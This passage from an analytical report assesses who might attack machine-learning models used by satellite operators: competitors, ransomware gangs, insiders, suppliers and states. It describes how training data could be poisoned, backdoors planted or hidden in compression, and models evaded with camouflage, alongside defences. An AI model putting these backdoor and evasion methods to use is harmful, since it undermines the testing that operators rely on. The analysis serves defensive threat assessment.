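Poisoning a competitor's data is a much bigger gamble than copying its model. Shigol and colleagues suggest that poisoning could delay a launch or degrade a service. To cause a delay, the poisoned model has to fail the operator's tests, and even then the operator might launch on schedule and upload a better model later, since a satellite can fly without a finished ship detector. Degrading a service requires a model that passes the tests despite a flaw bad enough to drive customers away.

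A backdoor could do both, because it stays hidden until its trigger appears. A company might use one against a rival when a government agency is comparing suppliers' models on the same pictures and a few missed vehicles could decide a large contract. The company would need access to the rival's training data beforehand and would have to know where the agency planned to test. With that much access, it could probably find out the rival's price instead, which would be more useful.

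The saboteur also shares the benefit with companies that took no risk. Suppose five companies divide a market equally and sabotage costs one of them $10 million in sales. If its customers spread evenly among the other four, the saboteur gains $2.5 million in sales and the other three companies gain $7.5 million between them. A saboteur gains most when there are only two suppliers, but then the victim also knows whom to suspect. Poisoning a public dataset is even less attractive, because the saboteur may have trained its own models on it.

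The legal and reputational risk that Peled and colleagues mention is probably greater for satellite companies than for most others, because many depend on governments for licences and contracts. Vantor, for example, sells satellite intelligence to the US Army and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. A company like that could lose far more in cancelled contracts than a court would order it to pay. A start-up about to run out of money has less to lose, but also less to spend on an attack.

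A company could try to protect itself by hiring someone else to carry out an attack. ENISA's *Space Threat Landscape* (2025) doesn't list commercial rivals as a separate category of attacker, but it does list hackers for hire and private companies that sell hacking tools to clients who want an advantage over their peers. Hired criminals would know who had paid them, though, and could ask for more money to keep quiet.

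Peled and colleagues know of no confirmed attack on a satellite model, so there is no confirmed case of a satellite company sabotaging a rival's. Theft is a more believable threat from competitors than sabotage, because it directly improves the thief's product and the victim may never notice.

### Ransomware and stolen passwords

Criminals attack space companies much as they attack hospitals and universities. Norm Laudermilch, Vantor's security chief, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Just Spies and Saboteurs* that criminals look for the victims most likely to pay a ransom. Most of the deceptive emails that space companies receive come from criminals who target many industries at once, using tools they can buy ready-made.

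Space ISAC, an industry group whose members share information about threats, collects reports of ransomware attacks. In *Space Sector at Risk as Ransomware Groups and Nation State Actors Collaborate*, its analyst Francis counted about 25 space-related organisations that ransomware groups had targeted in 2024. The figure doesn't cover the whole year, because his briefing was out by the end of October. Francis also thinks it may be too low, because many victims don't report attacks. However, it may overstate the number of criminal attacks, since some states use ransomware to disguise espionage.

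Kratos publishes Space ISAC's briefings, and later ones give larger numbers, but for different things.

| Period | What the figure includes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, to October at the latest | Space-related organisations targeted with ransomware | About 25 |
| January to August 2025 | Publicly reported cyber incidents of all kinds | About 117 |
| January to July 2026 | Publicly reported cyber incidents of all kinds | About 105 |
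| Part of 2026 | Claimed attacks on space and aerospace organisations | Just under 70 |

Kratos' *Year in Review 2025 Space Threat Assessment* gives the 2025 figure and reports that it was 118% higher than in the same months of 2024, which implies about 54 incidents in the earlier period. The 105 incidents come from Kratos' assessment for 2026. Both totals average about 15 a month, so the number of reported incidents of all kinds doubled in 2025 and then levelled off. Neither total shows whether ransomware became more common, because both also include hacktivism and espionage.

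The last figure in the table appears in Kratos' *Analysis of Data Extortion Actors and Initial Access Brokers*. More than half of the alleged victims were manufacturers, contractors and other suppliers, which often have weaker security than the large companies they work for. However, sellers on criminal forums often exaggerate or invent such claims.

Many gangs buy access to company networks from initial access brokers, who break in or obtain working passwords. In 2025, an average of about 19 days passed between a broker's advertisement and the victim's appearance on a ransomware group's website. A company that monitors the forums where brokers advertise might therefore have time to change its passwords before an attack. The average includes only victims who appeared on such a website, so it doesn't show how often an advertisement leads to an attack.

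One seller known as Zestix offered data from the file-sharing sites of about 50 organisations, including an Indonesian satellite operator and a Turkish aerospace manufacturer. Kratos' *Infostealers, Credential Abuse and the Weaponization of File Transfer Infrastructure* explains that Zestix logged in with passwords that malware had collected from infected computers. Some of the passwords had been in circulation for years. SecurityWeek adds that the accounts lacked a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, and that Zestix also sold access to the systems themselves.

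Hudson Rock's *Dozens of Global Companies Hacked via Cloud Credentials from Infostealer Infections*, the original report on Zestix, describes the sales as auctions. Zestix asked $150,000 for 77 gigabytes of data allegedly stolen from the Spanish airline Iberia. That price gives some idea of what a criminal hopes to earn from files that took little skill to steal, though a buyer may not have paid it.

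Attackers can also get information about space companies by stealing it from their suppliers. In May 2025 the Interlock ransomware group stole an estimated 4.2 terabytes of data from National Defense Corporation, an American military supplier, and its subsidiary AMTEC. Kratos' *Ransomware Attack by Interlock Targets National Defense Corporation* reports that the files Interlock published included data belonging to several important organisations in the space industry. Other criminals value such files because they show who supplies whom, which helps them choose their next target.

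### The European Space Agency breaches

ESA suffered two reported thefts in quick succession. A hacker called 888 claimed to have broken in on 18 December 2025 and offered 200 gigabytes of data for sale on BreachForums, a criminal website. According to SecurityWeek's *European Space Agency Confirms Breach After Hacker Offers to Sell Data*, the hacker claimed to have source code, passwords, configuration files and access tokens, which let programs log in without a password. ESA confirmed a breach but said it affected only a "very small number" of servers, which were outside its main network and used for unclassified engineering work.

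About a week after ESA played down the first breach, The Register reported that a group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters had taken another 500 gigabytes of data. Space.com's *Cyberthieves hit European Space Agency, stealing hundreds of gigabytes of data* says the files included spacecraft details, operating procedures and confidential material from contractors such as SpaceX and Airbus. The group told CyberInsider that it had entered ESA's systems in September 2025 through a publicly known flaw and that the flaw was still open. On 8 January 2026, ESA said the incidents had led to a criminal investigation.

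SecurityWeek says the first set of files was for sale, whereas Space.com says the hacker dumped it on a forum where anyone could get it. Both could be true if the hacker found no buyer or cared more about reputation than money.

The accounts also differ on how serious the thefts were. CyberInsider calls the second set of files highly sensitive, and CPO Magazine says they described how spacecraft fail and how operators control their orientation. Poirier told Space.com that the leaked material "did not seem highly critical" but that someone might combine it with data from later breaches to attack a space system. Her view fits the evidence better, because a manual could save an attacker months of preparation but doesn't give them access to a satellite.

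SecurityWeek and Space.com mention no machine learning models or training data among the stolen files. But the thieves say they took source code and access tokens, which an intruder would look for to reach a model. If the tokens had given access to training data, someone could have altered that data before ESA cancelled the tokens. Selling the tokens would have been easier than altering data, and the buyer wouldn't have needed to know anything about machine learning.

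### Is a model worth holding to ransom?

Criminals have already held data for ransom in the kind of cloud storage that satellite companies often use. In January 2025, a campaign called Codefinger targeted files in Amazon's cloud. The attackers misused a feature that lets customers encrypt data with their own keys, then demanded money for the keys. Kratos notes that companies often keep satellite pictures and sensor data in this kind of storage, but doesn't name a satellite company among the victims.

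A gang could do the same to a training pipeline, the collection of pictures, labels and programs that an operator uses to build its models. This would do little immediate harm. Finished models would keep working, and customers might not notice for weeks that the models had stopped improving. The gang would get a faster response by encrypting the computers that process each day's pictures, because deliveries would stop.

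The labels would be the operator's worst loss, since they may have taken experts years to produce. Backups remove most of the threat, as long as the intruder can't reach them too. A trained model is easy to store in several places, and the operator of an onboard model may have another copy in orbit.

Backups help less if the gang says it has altered the training data and offers, for a fee, to reveal which pictures it changed. The operator would need a backup from before the break-in, and it might not know when that was. If Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters told the truth about ESA, they had access for about three months before anyone reported the break-in. Shigol and colleagues recommend keeping earlier versions of a model so the operator can return to one that worked. The gang could also be bluffing, and checking the data might cost the operator more than the fee.

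Disabling a model on a satellite would be harder than attacking ground systems, and probably less profitable. Shigol and colleagues score how easily an attacker could reach a model in different parts of a satellite system, with 1 as the easiest. Ground systems score 0.7, the payload 0.4 and the bus 0.1. These scores are judgements, not measured probabilities, but BISI's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in North American Satellite Ground Segments* makes a similar assumption. It forecasts that criminals will probably attack a small North American ground station with ransomware, and says such incidents usually lead to leaked data rather than the loss of a satellite.

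Even a gang that gained access to the satellite would have little leverage from disabling its model. Encrypted files on the ground stay encrypted after the operator has thrown the intruder out, but a satellite operator that regained control could upload its own copy of the model, although a slow radio link could make this take some time. In the meantime, a satellite that had lost its cloud filter could send down unfiltered pictures. Shigol and colleagues advise operators to keep simple rules in reserve for essential jobs such as managing power, which would also reduce the pressure to pay. A gang able to command the satellite would frighten the owner much more by threatening to destroy it than by disabling a filter.

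The victim also has to be able to pay. Shigol and colleagues rate private and research operators as the easiest to attack because they have little money for security, so they can't afford a large ransom either. They rate governments, which have more money, as the hardest to attack. Commercial companies fall in between, and one that can't make or deliver its product may be desperate. Via Satellite reports Poirier's warning that a cyber attack could halt a satellite manufacturer's production line. It also reports her view that an attack bankrupted the Australian company NewSat, though companies seldom fail for a single reason.

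If the victim refused to pay, the gang could try to sell the model. It would attract fewer buyers than stolen passwords or network access, because few people could use a ship detector designed for a particular camera. The obvious buyers are competing companies, which would take a serious legal risk for something they might be able to build themselves. A buyer would also want the labels and some instructions, so the gang would have to steal much more than the model file.

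The gang's best chance of making money would be to threaten to publish the model. Backups don't protect against that, and the threat would worry an operator whose model detects military vehicles, because anyone with a copy could look for ways to hide from it. But the operator could never be sure that the gang had deleted its copy after payment. The operator's military customers would probably insist on a new model even if it paid, which would give it much less reason to pay.

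## How much damage could an insider do?

A gang that wants to hold a model to ransom first has to get into the network where the operator keeps it, but an insider is already there. An operator insider works for the organisation that runs the satellite, for example as a mission controller or data scientist. A contractor works for another company but has an account on the operator's systems, perhaps to label pictures or maintain an antenna. A supply-chain insider works for a company that sells the operator a camera, chip or ready-made model, and may never log in to the operator's network.

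Shigol and colleagues think insiders act for personal gain, under coercion or out of ideology. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a proposal for what AI companies should tell regulators, adds grievances and work for a foreign government. These motives can overlap. Lin and colleagues imagine a database manager who accepts a bribe because her mother has mounting medical bills, then feeds false data into a satellite's security system. She does it for money, but whoever bribes her also exploits her desperation.

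An insider's motive affects how long the damage stays hidden. A thief wants the model to keep working so that nobody investigates, while an employee with a grudge may be happy to see the whole project fail.

### Following a model into orbit

Suppose an operator is building a model to find ships in satellite pictures, and an insider wants the model to miss tankers with striped decks. This invented example shows who could interfere at each step.

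The operator starts by collecting old pictures to train the model. An archivist could delete most of those that contain striped tankers, so the model would have little chance to learn what such tankers look like. A colleague might notice that the files no longer matched the catalogue, unless the archivist also maintained it. Weber and Franke consider insiders the most likely source of poisoned mission data, because recruiting someone with access is probably easier than breaking in.

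Next, people mark the ships in each picture. A labeller could leave the striped tankers unmarked. If two people labelled every picture, their disagreement would reveal the problem, but with one labeller per picture, only a spot check would. A labeller who was caught could still blame carelessness. Weber and Franke list insiders as a likely source of 11 of the 16 risks they identify, more than any other kind of attacker. They also list human error as a source of six of those 11.

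The engineer who trains the model chooses the code, the settings and often an existing model to start from. That engineer could plant a backdoor or edit the parameters after training. Tests would catch a general loss of accuracy, but if the model had been altered to miss tankers, they would catch that only if the test pictures included tankers.

Engineers may compress the model to fit it on the satellite, either by storing its numbers less precisely or by removing parts that contribute little. Compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so an insider could pass off deliberate damage as a normal side effect. They could choose settings that keep the average score high but make the model worse at recognising rare ships. To detect this, a colleague would have to compare the results for each type of ship before and after compression.

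Whoever prepares the upload could replace the approved model with another. Testing has finished by then, so nobody might check the file again. To catch this, the satellite could send back a digital fingerprint of the file it received, and another employee would have to compare it with the fingerprint of the approved version.

After launch, the operator may retrain the model on new pictures, and an insider could add false examples a few at a time. These are harder to catch if satellites train a model together. Satellites are often out of contact, so their updates arrive late and out of date. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026), a survey of machine learning across groups of satellites, warns that malicious updates can be mistaken for legitimate ones that were delayed. Weber and Franke advise operators to collect the new data, check it for poisoning and then retrain under controlled conditions,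 rather than let a working model learn unsupervised.

An insider who interferes early can deny it more easily but can't be sure of the result. A labeller who omits tankers doesn't know whether that will matter once the model has trained on thousands of other pictures. Someone who swaps the model file at upload knows exactly what the satellite will run, but leaves more evidence.

### Two attacks on simulated spacecraft

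Thummala and colleagues tested a poisoning attack and an evasion attack in software. They used NASA's core Flight System with OnAIR, a NASA platform for trying out AI in simulated flight software.

For the poisoning attack, they trained a model on sensor data from one flight of New Shepard, Blue Origin's reusable suborbital rocket. The model predicted one component of the rocket's change in velocity from other velocities and angles, which a guidance system could use during landing. It learned by stochastic gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error:

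new parameters = old parameters − (learning rate × gradient)

The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, and the learning rate sets how far they move. If the steps are too large, they overshoot and the error can grow. The researchers wrote malware that raised the learning rate to between 0.5 and 0.9 and retrained the model. They measured the damage by the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and true values.

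| Version | Learning rate | Mean squared error (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.001 | 0 |
| Normal | 0.05 | 3 × 10²² |
| Normal | 0.1 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Normal | 0.5 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Attacked | 0.62 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Attacked | 0.80 | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Attacked | 0.85 | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Attacked | 0.90 | 8.8 × 10²⁵ |

The attack made the model useless, but the damage was obvious. The square root of the largest figure gives a typical error of about nine trillion, far more than any rocket's velocity could change, and the simplest plausibility check would reject such a prediction. The model was also useless at a learning rate of 0.05 without any malware, so the experiment mostly confirms that this training method fails when the steps are too big. An insider who wanted to stay hidden would need to cause a much smaller error, which the researchers didn't try.

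The evasion attack targeted a crater classifier, which stood in for the system that chose a safe landing spot for the Perseverance rover on Mars. Malware added random noise to each frame of the landing footage before it reached the classifier. A pixel with a brightness of 100 would typically change by about 10. The classifier had recognised unsafe spots with more than 50% confidence, but with the noise it could no longer identify the craters. The rover's real landing system might have done better, since it has to cope with some noise from its own camera.

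The two attacks involved a suborbital rocket and a Mars lander rather than satellites, and they require different kinds of access. For the poisoning attack, the researchers assumed a remote intruder who had broken into the ground systems and could rewrite the spacecraft's storage drive. An insider at the operator with permission to upload models would have the same power without breaking in, and a supplier could deliver the altered model before launch.

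The evasion attack requires hidden software between the camera and the model. A supplier of onboard parts would be well placed to install it, though an intruder with control of the spacecraft might also be able to. Thummala and colleagues think insiders are the most likely to know a model's internals, but neither attack needed much of that knowledge.

### Could a supplier hide something on board?

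In *SpyChain*, Vanlyssel, Sobrados and colleagues (2025) tested an attack through a supplier in NOS3, NASA's simulator for small satellites. They assumed that an insider at a parts company could plant code in a component before launch. Buyers seldom get the source code for such parts, so they can check that a part works but can't see everything it does. Once installed, any component in the core Flight System can read the others' messages and send its own without proving its identity.

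The researchers built five versions of the attack, and all of them passed integration and testing. In two versions, a single component waited for a timer or for signs that the satellite was in orbit, then secretly transmitted telemetry to the ground. In the other three, one component watched for the right moment and another transmitted the telemetry. Operators could in principle have spotted the pair when they communicated over the satellite's internal network, but the ground software could not detect communication through a temporary file. The malicious components could also crash the flight software or send false warnings, such as one about a drop in propellant pressure.

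None of the five versions attacked a model, but a component that can send false readings could mislead a fault-detection model. If the operator later retrained the model on that telemetry, the false readings would become training data. The simulation was also limited, because NOS3 transmits to only one ground station and the researchers had to assume that it belonged to the attacker.

Vanlyssel and colleagues think a malicious supplier is much more plausible than a malicious member of the flight software team, whose work goes through several layers of review. This is convincing for ordinary code but less so for models, because a model is largely a long list of numbers that a reviewer can't interpret by reading them. A mission with strict code review might still accept a new model because it scored well on a test.

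### What real insiders have done

The court case closest to satellites is Chenguang Gong's theft of files from a company in the Los Angeles area, which hired him in January 2023 to manage the design of chips for its infrared sensors. By the time it dismissed him on 26 April, he had copied more than 3,600 files, including blueprints for sensors that detect missile launches from space, to his own storage devices. He copied more than 1,800 of them after accepting a job with a competitor. Gong pleaded guilty, and in 2025 a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Prosecutors linked the theft to his earlier applications to Chinese government programmes that recruit foreign expertise.

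Gong started copying files within three months of joining, so an insider doesn't need years to reach valuable secrets. But he took designs for sensor hardware, and the prosecutors don't accuse him of altering anything or accessing a model. Someone who knew how such a sensor worked might design better decoys for it, which would also mislead any model that analysed its data.

The best-known accusation of sabotaged training comes from outside the space industry. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company claimed that he tampered with code in a model training project in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated (TechNode, 2024). A paper the intern had co-authored later won a prize at a major AI conference (Xu, 2024, *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global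 AI Paper Award*).

Fortune (2024) reported social media claims of up to $10 million in damage, but ByteDance sued for far less and said its official projects were unaffected. If ByteDance's account is right, one junior researcher disrupted training for weeks at a company that probably employs many more machine learning engineers than most satellite operators do. But ByteDance noticed, and it has not accused him of secretly putting a flawed model into use. The case is therefore better evidence that an insider could delay a satellite model than that one could plant a backdoor in it.

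Some insiders are hired under false identities. In April 2026 an American court sentenced two men to 108 and 92 months in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote jobs. The scheme used at least 80 stolen identities to place workers at more than 100 companies, and earned North Korea's government more than $5 million. Helpers kept the companies' laptops in American homes, and the workers operated them from abroad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* also reports that someone overseas used this access to take export-controlled data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

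Prosecutors didn't name any satellite company or accuse anyone of altering a model. The workers seem to have mainly wanted the wages. But people can also label images and train models remotely, so a satellite operator that hired one of these workers might have given a hostile government access to its training data.

### Are insiders too rare to worry about?

Most people who work on satellites will never want to sabotage one, and anyone who did would be one of only a few suspects. But a small risk per person can add up. Suppose that 200 people at an operator and its suppliers could alter a model, and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of trying in any year. There is then about an 18% chance that at least one of them tries within ten years. If only 20 people had access, the chance would be about 2%. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real rate, but they show why limiting access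 helps.

An insider also needs few other resources. An outsider who wants to alter training data has to get into the network, find the data and avoid detection, which could take a skilled team months. An engineer who maintains the data could alter it in an afternoon. Gong needed only his work laptop and three storage devices. Peled and colleagues note that recruiting an insider also makes an outsider's attack simpler and easier to hide.

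An insider may still lack the permissions or skills an attack needs. A labeller usually can't upload a model, and the person who uploads it may not know how to build a backdoor. Having the opportunity also doesn't make an attack likely. The method in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) rates whether an organisation's controls would allow an insider's attack and, by design, doesn't estimate how often anyone would try.

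Insiders are probably hardest to stop when they have outside help. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, even leading AI developers have acknowledged that they can't yet defend against insiders who work with foreign intelligence services. Satellite operators with smaller security budgets are unlikely to do better.

### What would stop them

Split approvals mean that nobody can both change a model and approve the change. One engineer might train the ship detector, another test it on pictures the first has never seen, and a third upload it. Weber and Franke suggest applying the same idea to data. The operator would store fingerprints of the training pictures where the people who handle the pictures can't reach them, then check the pictures against the fingerprints before training. This would expose the archivist who deleted the tankers, but only if the operator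 had made the fingerprints before the deletion. Split approvals also fail if the people collude, and a university team of five may be too small to divide the work.

A signed model carries a digital signature from whoever approved it, and the satellite won't load a model without one. This would stop anyone without the signing key from swapping the file at upload. It would also block the altered model in the poisoning simulation if the spacecraft checked the signature every time it loaded the model. But a signature doesn't prove that a model is safe. If the tester misses a backdoor, the satellite will still load the model. A model that keeps learning in orbit is harder to protect this way, because it changes after signing.

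With reproducible training, a second team trains the model again with the same data, code and settings and should get an identical file. A mismatch would expose an engineer who had secretly edited the parameters or added pictures. Retraining wouldn't expose the labeller, because both models would learn from the same wrong labels. Exact matches can also be hard to get, since chips that do many calculations at once may round numbers slightly differently each time. The teams might have to compare the models' behaviour instead, which could miss a backdoor if nobody tried its trigger.

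None of these controls would stop an attacker who leaves the model alone and corrupts its input, as in the Mars landing simulation. To guard against malicious components, Vanlyssel and colleagues recommend making each part prove its identity on the satellite's internal network, restricting what its software can do and watching for unusual behaviour. Gong's employer might have stopped his theft sooner by blocking personal storage devices on work laptops, or by setting an alarm for anyone who copied thousands of files in a month.

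## What can states do that others cannot?

A state can get most of what other attackers have, because its foreign intelligence service can recruit an insider, hire a gang or arm a militia. It can also test an attack with its own satellites. An army that wants to hide missile launchers can disguise one, photograph it with camera and radar satellites, and run several image-analysis models on the pictures before anyone's life depends on the disguise. A hobbyist could order a commercial satellite picture of a disguised car, but the satellite company would then have the picture too.

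Pavur and Martinovic rate only militaries and intelligence agencies as capable of all 16 kinds of attack in their table. They expect militaries to be willing to carry out 13 of the 16, but intelligence agencies only seven. An agency that jams or hijacks a satellite gives up a chance to listen to it.

### Which attacks suit which aim?

States attack satellite systems to collect intelligence, to deceive an opponent's sensors or to disable systems in a war. Most of the goals that Peled and colleagues list for states, including eavesdropping, technology theft, tampering and sabotage, fit one of these aims.

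A spy wants to copy something and leave the model working. Someone who stole a ship detector could learn which ships it tends to miss. Membership inference might reveal that an agency had photographed a particular base. But the models most worth spying on are secret, and outsiders can't query them, so a state would usually have to break in or recruit an insider. An intruder who gets that far can often copy the training pictures too, without having to reconstruct them from the model.

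Evasion, poisoning and backdoors suit deception because they can make a model wrong about a few things while the opponent continues to trust it. A backdoor is especially attractive to a military, which could wait until a war began to use the trigger, perhaps a marking on the roofs of its vehicles. Until then, the opponent would have no errors to investigate. Spying also helps with deception, since a state that has stolen a model can test its disguises on it.

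Attacks on models are least useful for disabling systems, because a commander can test a jammer beforehand, but the opponent may have recently retrained a poisoned model. Overloading a beam-scheduling model would be an exception if operators came to depend on one.

### Spying, and practising for something worse

Someone may have broken into two American science satellites, Landsat-7 and Terra, as early as 2007. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described four episodes in its 2011 report. Landsat-7 experienced at least 12 minutes of interference in October 2007 and again in July 2008, and staff discovered the first episode only after the second. Terra experienced at least two minutes in June 2008 and at least nine that October. The commission said that both times, whoever was responsible completed every step needed to command Terra but sent no commands.

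The commission suspected the intruder had used the internet connection of a commercial ground station on Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. It said the techniques were consistent with Chinese military writings but didn't claim to have proved China was responsible. China denied involvement, and the station's operator said it had found no sign of a break-in. NASA confirmed two suspicious events involving Terra and said nobody had altered or captured any data. A state is a plausible suspect, but the public evidence doesn't identify one.

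If the commission was right, somebody gained the ability to control a satellite but did not use it. A publicity seeker is unlikely to have stopped there, but a state might have if it only wanted to know whether it could take control in a war. An intruder who reached a satellite's model could similarly confirm that the operator's system would accept a different model file, then leave the original in place.

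In 2018 the security company Symantec reported that a group it called Thrip, working from computers in China, had broken into a satellite operator and looked for machines running the software that monitors and controls satellites. Symantec thought the group might want to disrupt satellites as well as spy. The same access would serve either purpose, so the victim can't tell which to expect.

Other spies ask for what they want. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Song Wu, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned aerospace company, with posing as friends and colleagues of American researchers and emailing them to request restricted software and source code. The targets included NASA staff. Prosecutors don't mention machine learning models, but a researcher who would email source code to a colleague would probably email a model too.

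In 2026, APT33, a hacking group linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, emailed aerospace companies invitations to the Abu Dhabi Space Debate, an annual conference that attracts senior people from around the world. The emails carried malware for stealing data. Via Satellite reports that nobody outside the group knows how widely the campaign spread or whether it succeeded.

State-linked groups also use job offers as bait. Kratos describes an Iran-linked group, Mirage Kitten, that poses as recruiters to get long-term access to aerospace, defence and telecoms networks. A North Korean campaign called Contagious Interview sends applicants coding assignments that contain malware. The assignments reach people who write software, some of whom may be logged in to the system where their employer trains its models. There is no public evidence that either campaign has reached a satellite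 model.

### The attack on Viasat

The best-documented state attack on a satellite service came at the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It targeted KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network owned by the American company Viasat. The network served homes and businesses across Europe, as well as Ukraine's military and police.

According to Viasat's March 2022 account, the attackers got in through a badly configured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect to a private network from elsewhere. They then moved through the part of the network trusted for management to the systems that control customers' modems. On the morning of 24 February 2022, modems in Ukraine began sending floods of malicious traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. The attackers then used ordinary management commands to overwrite important data in the memory of many modems at once, leaving them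 unable to connect to the network.

The day after Viasat published its account, the security company SentinelOne described malware it called AcidRain, which wipes the storage of modems and routers and then restarts them. SentinelOne believed the attackers had sent it to the modems through Viasat's management system, and Viasat said the analysis was consistent with its own findings. AcidRain resembled part of VPNFilter, earlier malware that American authorities had linked to Russian military intelligence, though SentinelOne had only medium confidence that the two were connected.

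Viasat said the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. One of its executives, speaking at a hacker convention in 2023, put the number of affected modems at 40,000 to 45,000. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements, although it had found that a factory reset could restore a wiped modem. The attack did not harm the satellite.

The German company Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, mostly in central Europe, with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept producing electricity, but technicians couldn't monitor or reset them remotely. Customers of internet providers in France and several other countries also lost their connections.

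On 10 May, 11 weeks after the attack, the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and other governments blamed Russia. The British cyber security agency called Russian responsibility "almost certain". American officials said Russia had meant to disrupt Ukrainian command and control, and that the damage elsewhere in Europe was a side effect.

The attack's military effect is less clear. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, said in March 2022 that it had caused a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. He later explained that the military relied mainly on landlines and used the satellite service as a backup, so the loss mattered less than many people had assumed.

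The attackers controlled a system built to send commands to thousands of devices, which carried them out automatically. They did not attack a model, but the same route would have suited someone who wanted to, because an operator that updates models on satellites or terminals needs a system like that. If the modems had used a model to choose frequencies, for example, the attackers might have used their access to send a subtly worse version to all of them.

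The attackers chose to wipe the modems instead, which made sense at the time. Russia was about to invade openly, so it had little to gain from a fault that engineers would spend months trying to explain. The attackers had probably lost their access by the afternoon, but they had used it on the day when it was most useful.

Even so, governments took 11 weeks to publicly name Russia, although investigators had the malware and the war gave Russia an obvious motive. Investigators of a poisoned model might have neither kind of evidence. The effects might also reach places the attackers never intended. German wind turbines were affected because they shared a network with Ukrainian customers, though Russia presumably had no interest in them. An attack on a general image model could spread in the same way, through the many companies that adapt the model for their own satellites.

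### Getting into the supply chain

An insider at a parts company could hide code in a component. A state can do that on a far larger scale, or buy the parts company.

Russia's foreign intelligence service planted a backdoor in updates to Orion, a program from the American company SolarWinds that organisations use to monitor their networks. The operation came to light in December 2020. About 18,000 customers installed the updates. The intruders then broke further into roughly 100 companies and nine American government agencies, and The Washington Post reported that NASA was one of the agencies. The updates carried SolarWinds' digital signature because the intruders had inserted their code before the company signed them. Signing a satellite's models would likewise fail to protect them if a state altered them before the operator approved them.

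In 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, and had it build machines whose encryption they could break. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued until 2018. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the full story in 2020. A company that labels satellite pictures, or sells models for customers to adapt, could serve a modern intelligence agency just as well, though nobody has exposed one that does.

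Supply-chain operations can also disable their targets. Israel sold Hezbollah pagers with explosives inside through front companies, then kept the secret for months while the group's members carried them. Thousands of the pagers exploded in September 2024. The operation killed bystanders, including children, and it could work only once.

Patience may set states apart from other attackers more than money does. Someone using the name Jia Tan did useful volunteer work for more than two years on XZ Utils, a free compression program in most versions of Linux, until the maintainer trusted them to release new versions. In 2024 Jia Tan put a backdoor in one. A Microsoft engineer found it by chance when he noticed that logins were taking half a second too long. Many researchers suspect a state, mainly because few other attackers would wait that long, but nobody has established who Jia Tan was. Satellite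 builders use free software too, and a backdoor in a machine learning model would not cause the login delay that exposed this one.

### Who are the decoys meant to fool?

Militaries have built decoys for as long as other militaries have had observers in the air. Now a model may analyze a satellite picture before a person sees it, which gives militaries a reason to attack the model. But a picture of a decoy rarely shows whether it was meant to fool a model or a person.

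In August 2022, Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The copies were meant to fool Russian drones and the people watching the video. The officials confirmed the intent to deceive but did not mention satellites or machine learning models.

Russia's intentions are harder to establish. In 2023, commercial satellite images showed the outline of a bomber painted on the ground at Engels air base, and real bombers there with car tyres covering their wings. The painted bomber must have been meant to mislead somebody, but it would work poorly against a careful analyst, because paint casts no shadow, and would be even less effective against radar, which barely detects paint.

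There are at least three possible explanations for the tyres on the aircraft's wings. A NATO official thought they might protect the aircraft against drones. Other observers thought they might confuse missiles that steer by comparing images from their sensors with a stored picture. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

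Moore's remark is the strongest public evidence that a military has confused image-analysis models in the field. But Moore was describing the tyres' effect on models, and Russia has not said why it uses them. Russia may also be trying to confuse the models in missiles and drones, rather than those that analyse satellite pictures. The tyres do not work against everything. When Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases in June 2025, Ukrainian footage showed drones reaching aircraft that still had tyres on their wings.

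Russia needed to know very little to use tyres against image-recognition models. A model learns what aircraft look like from old pictures, and until 2023 almost none of those showed aircraft covered in tyres. Anything unusual enough might have had the same effect. The model's owner can respond just as simply, by adding pictures of bombers with tyres to the training data. Russia would then have to try something else, and each change might work for a few weeks.

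Defence researchers have also published more elaborate methods. In 2020 a team that included TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works for the country's defence ministry, added computer-designed patches to military aircraft in aerial pictures. The patches covered only part of each aircraft but could stop a detector from finding it. The team called them a realistic alternative to camouflage nets, which are impractical for something as big as a plane. In 2022 researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University, a Chinese university with close ties to the defence industry, designed patches that could hide aircraft even when the patches lay on the ground nearby.

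RAND was more sceptical in a study for the US Defense Department the same year. It concluded that these attacks pose less risk to military systems than academic research implies, because attackers need to know so much about the target model and have few practical ways to deliver the attack. Combining several sensors makes the attacks harder still. A printed pattern that fools a camera has no effect on a radar satellite, and an aircraft that radar detects but the camera's model misses would attract attention.

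RAND's objection is convincing for most attackers, but states are best able to overcome it. They can steal the model, or at least test a pattern on many similar models. Even so, a state would probably try ordinary camouflage first.

### Comparing national programmes

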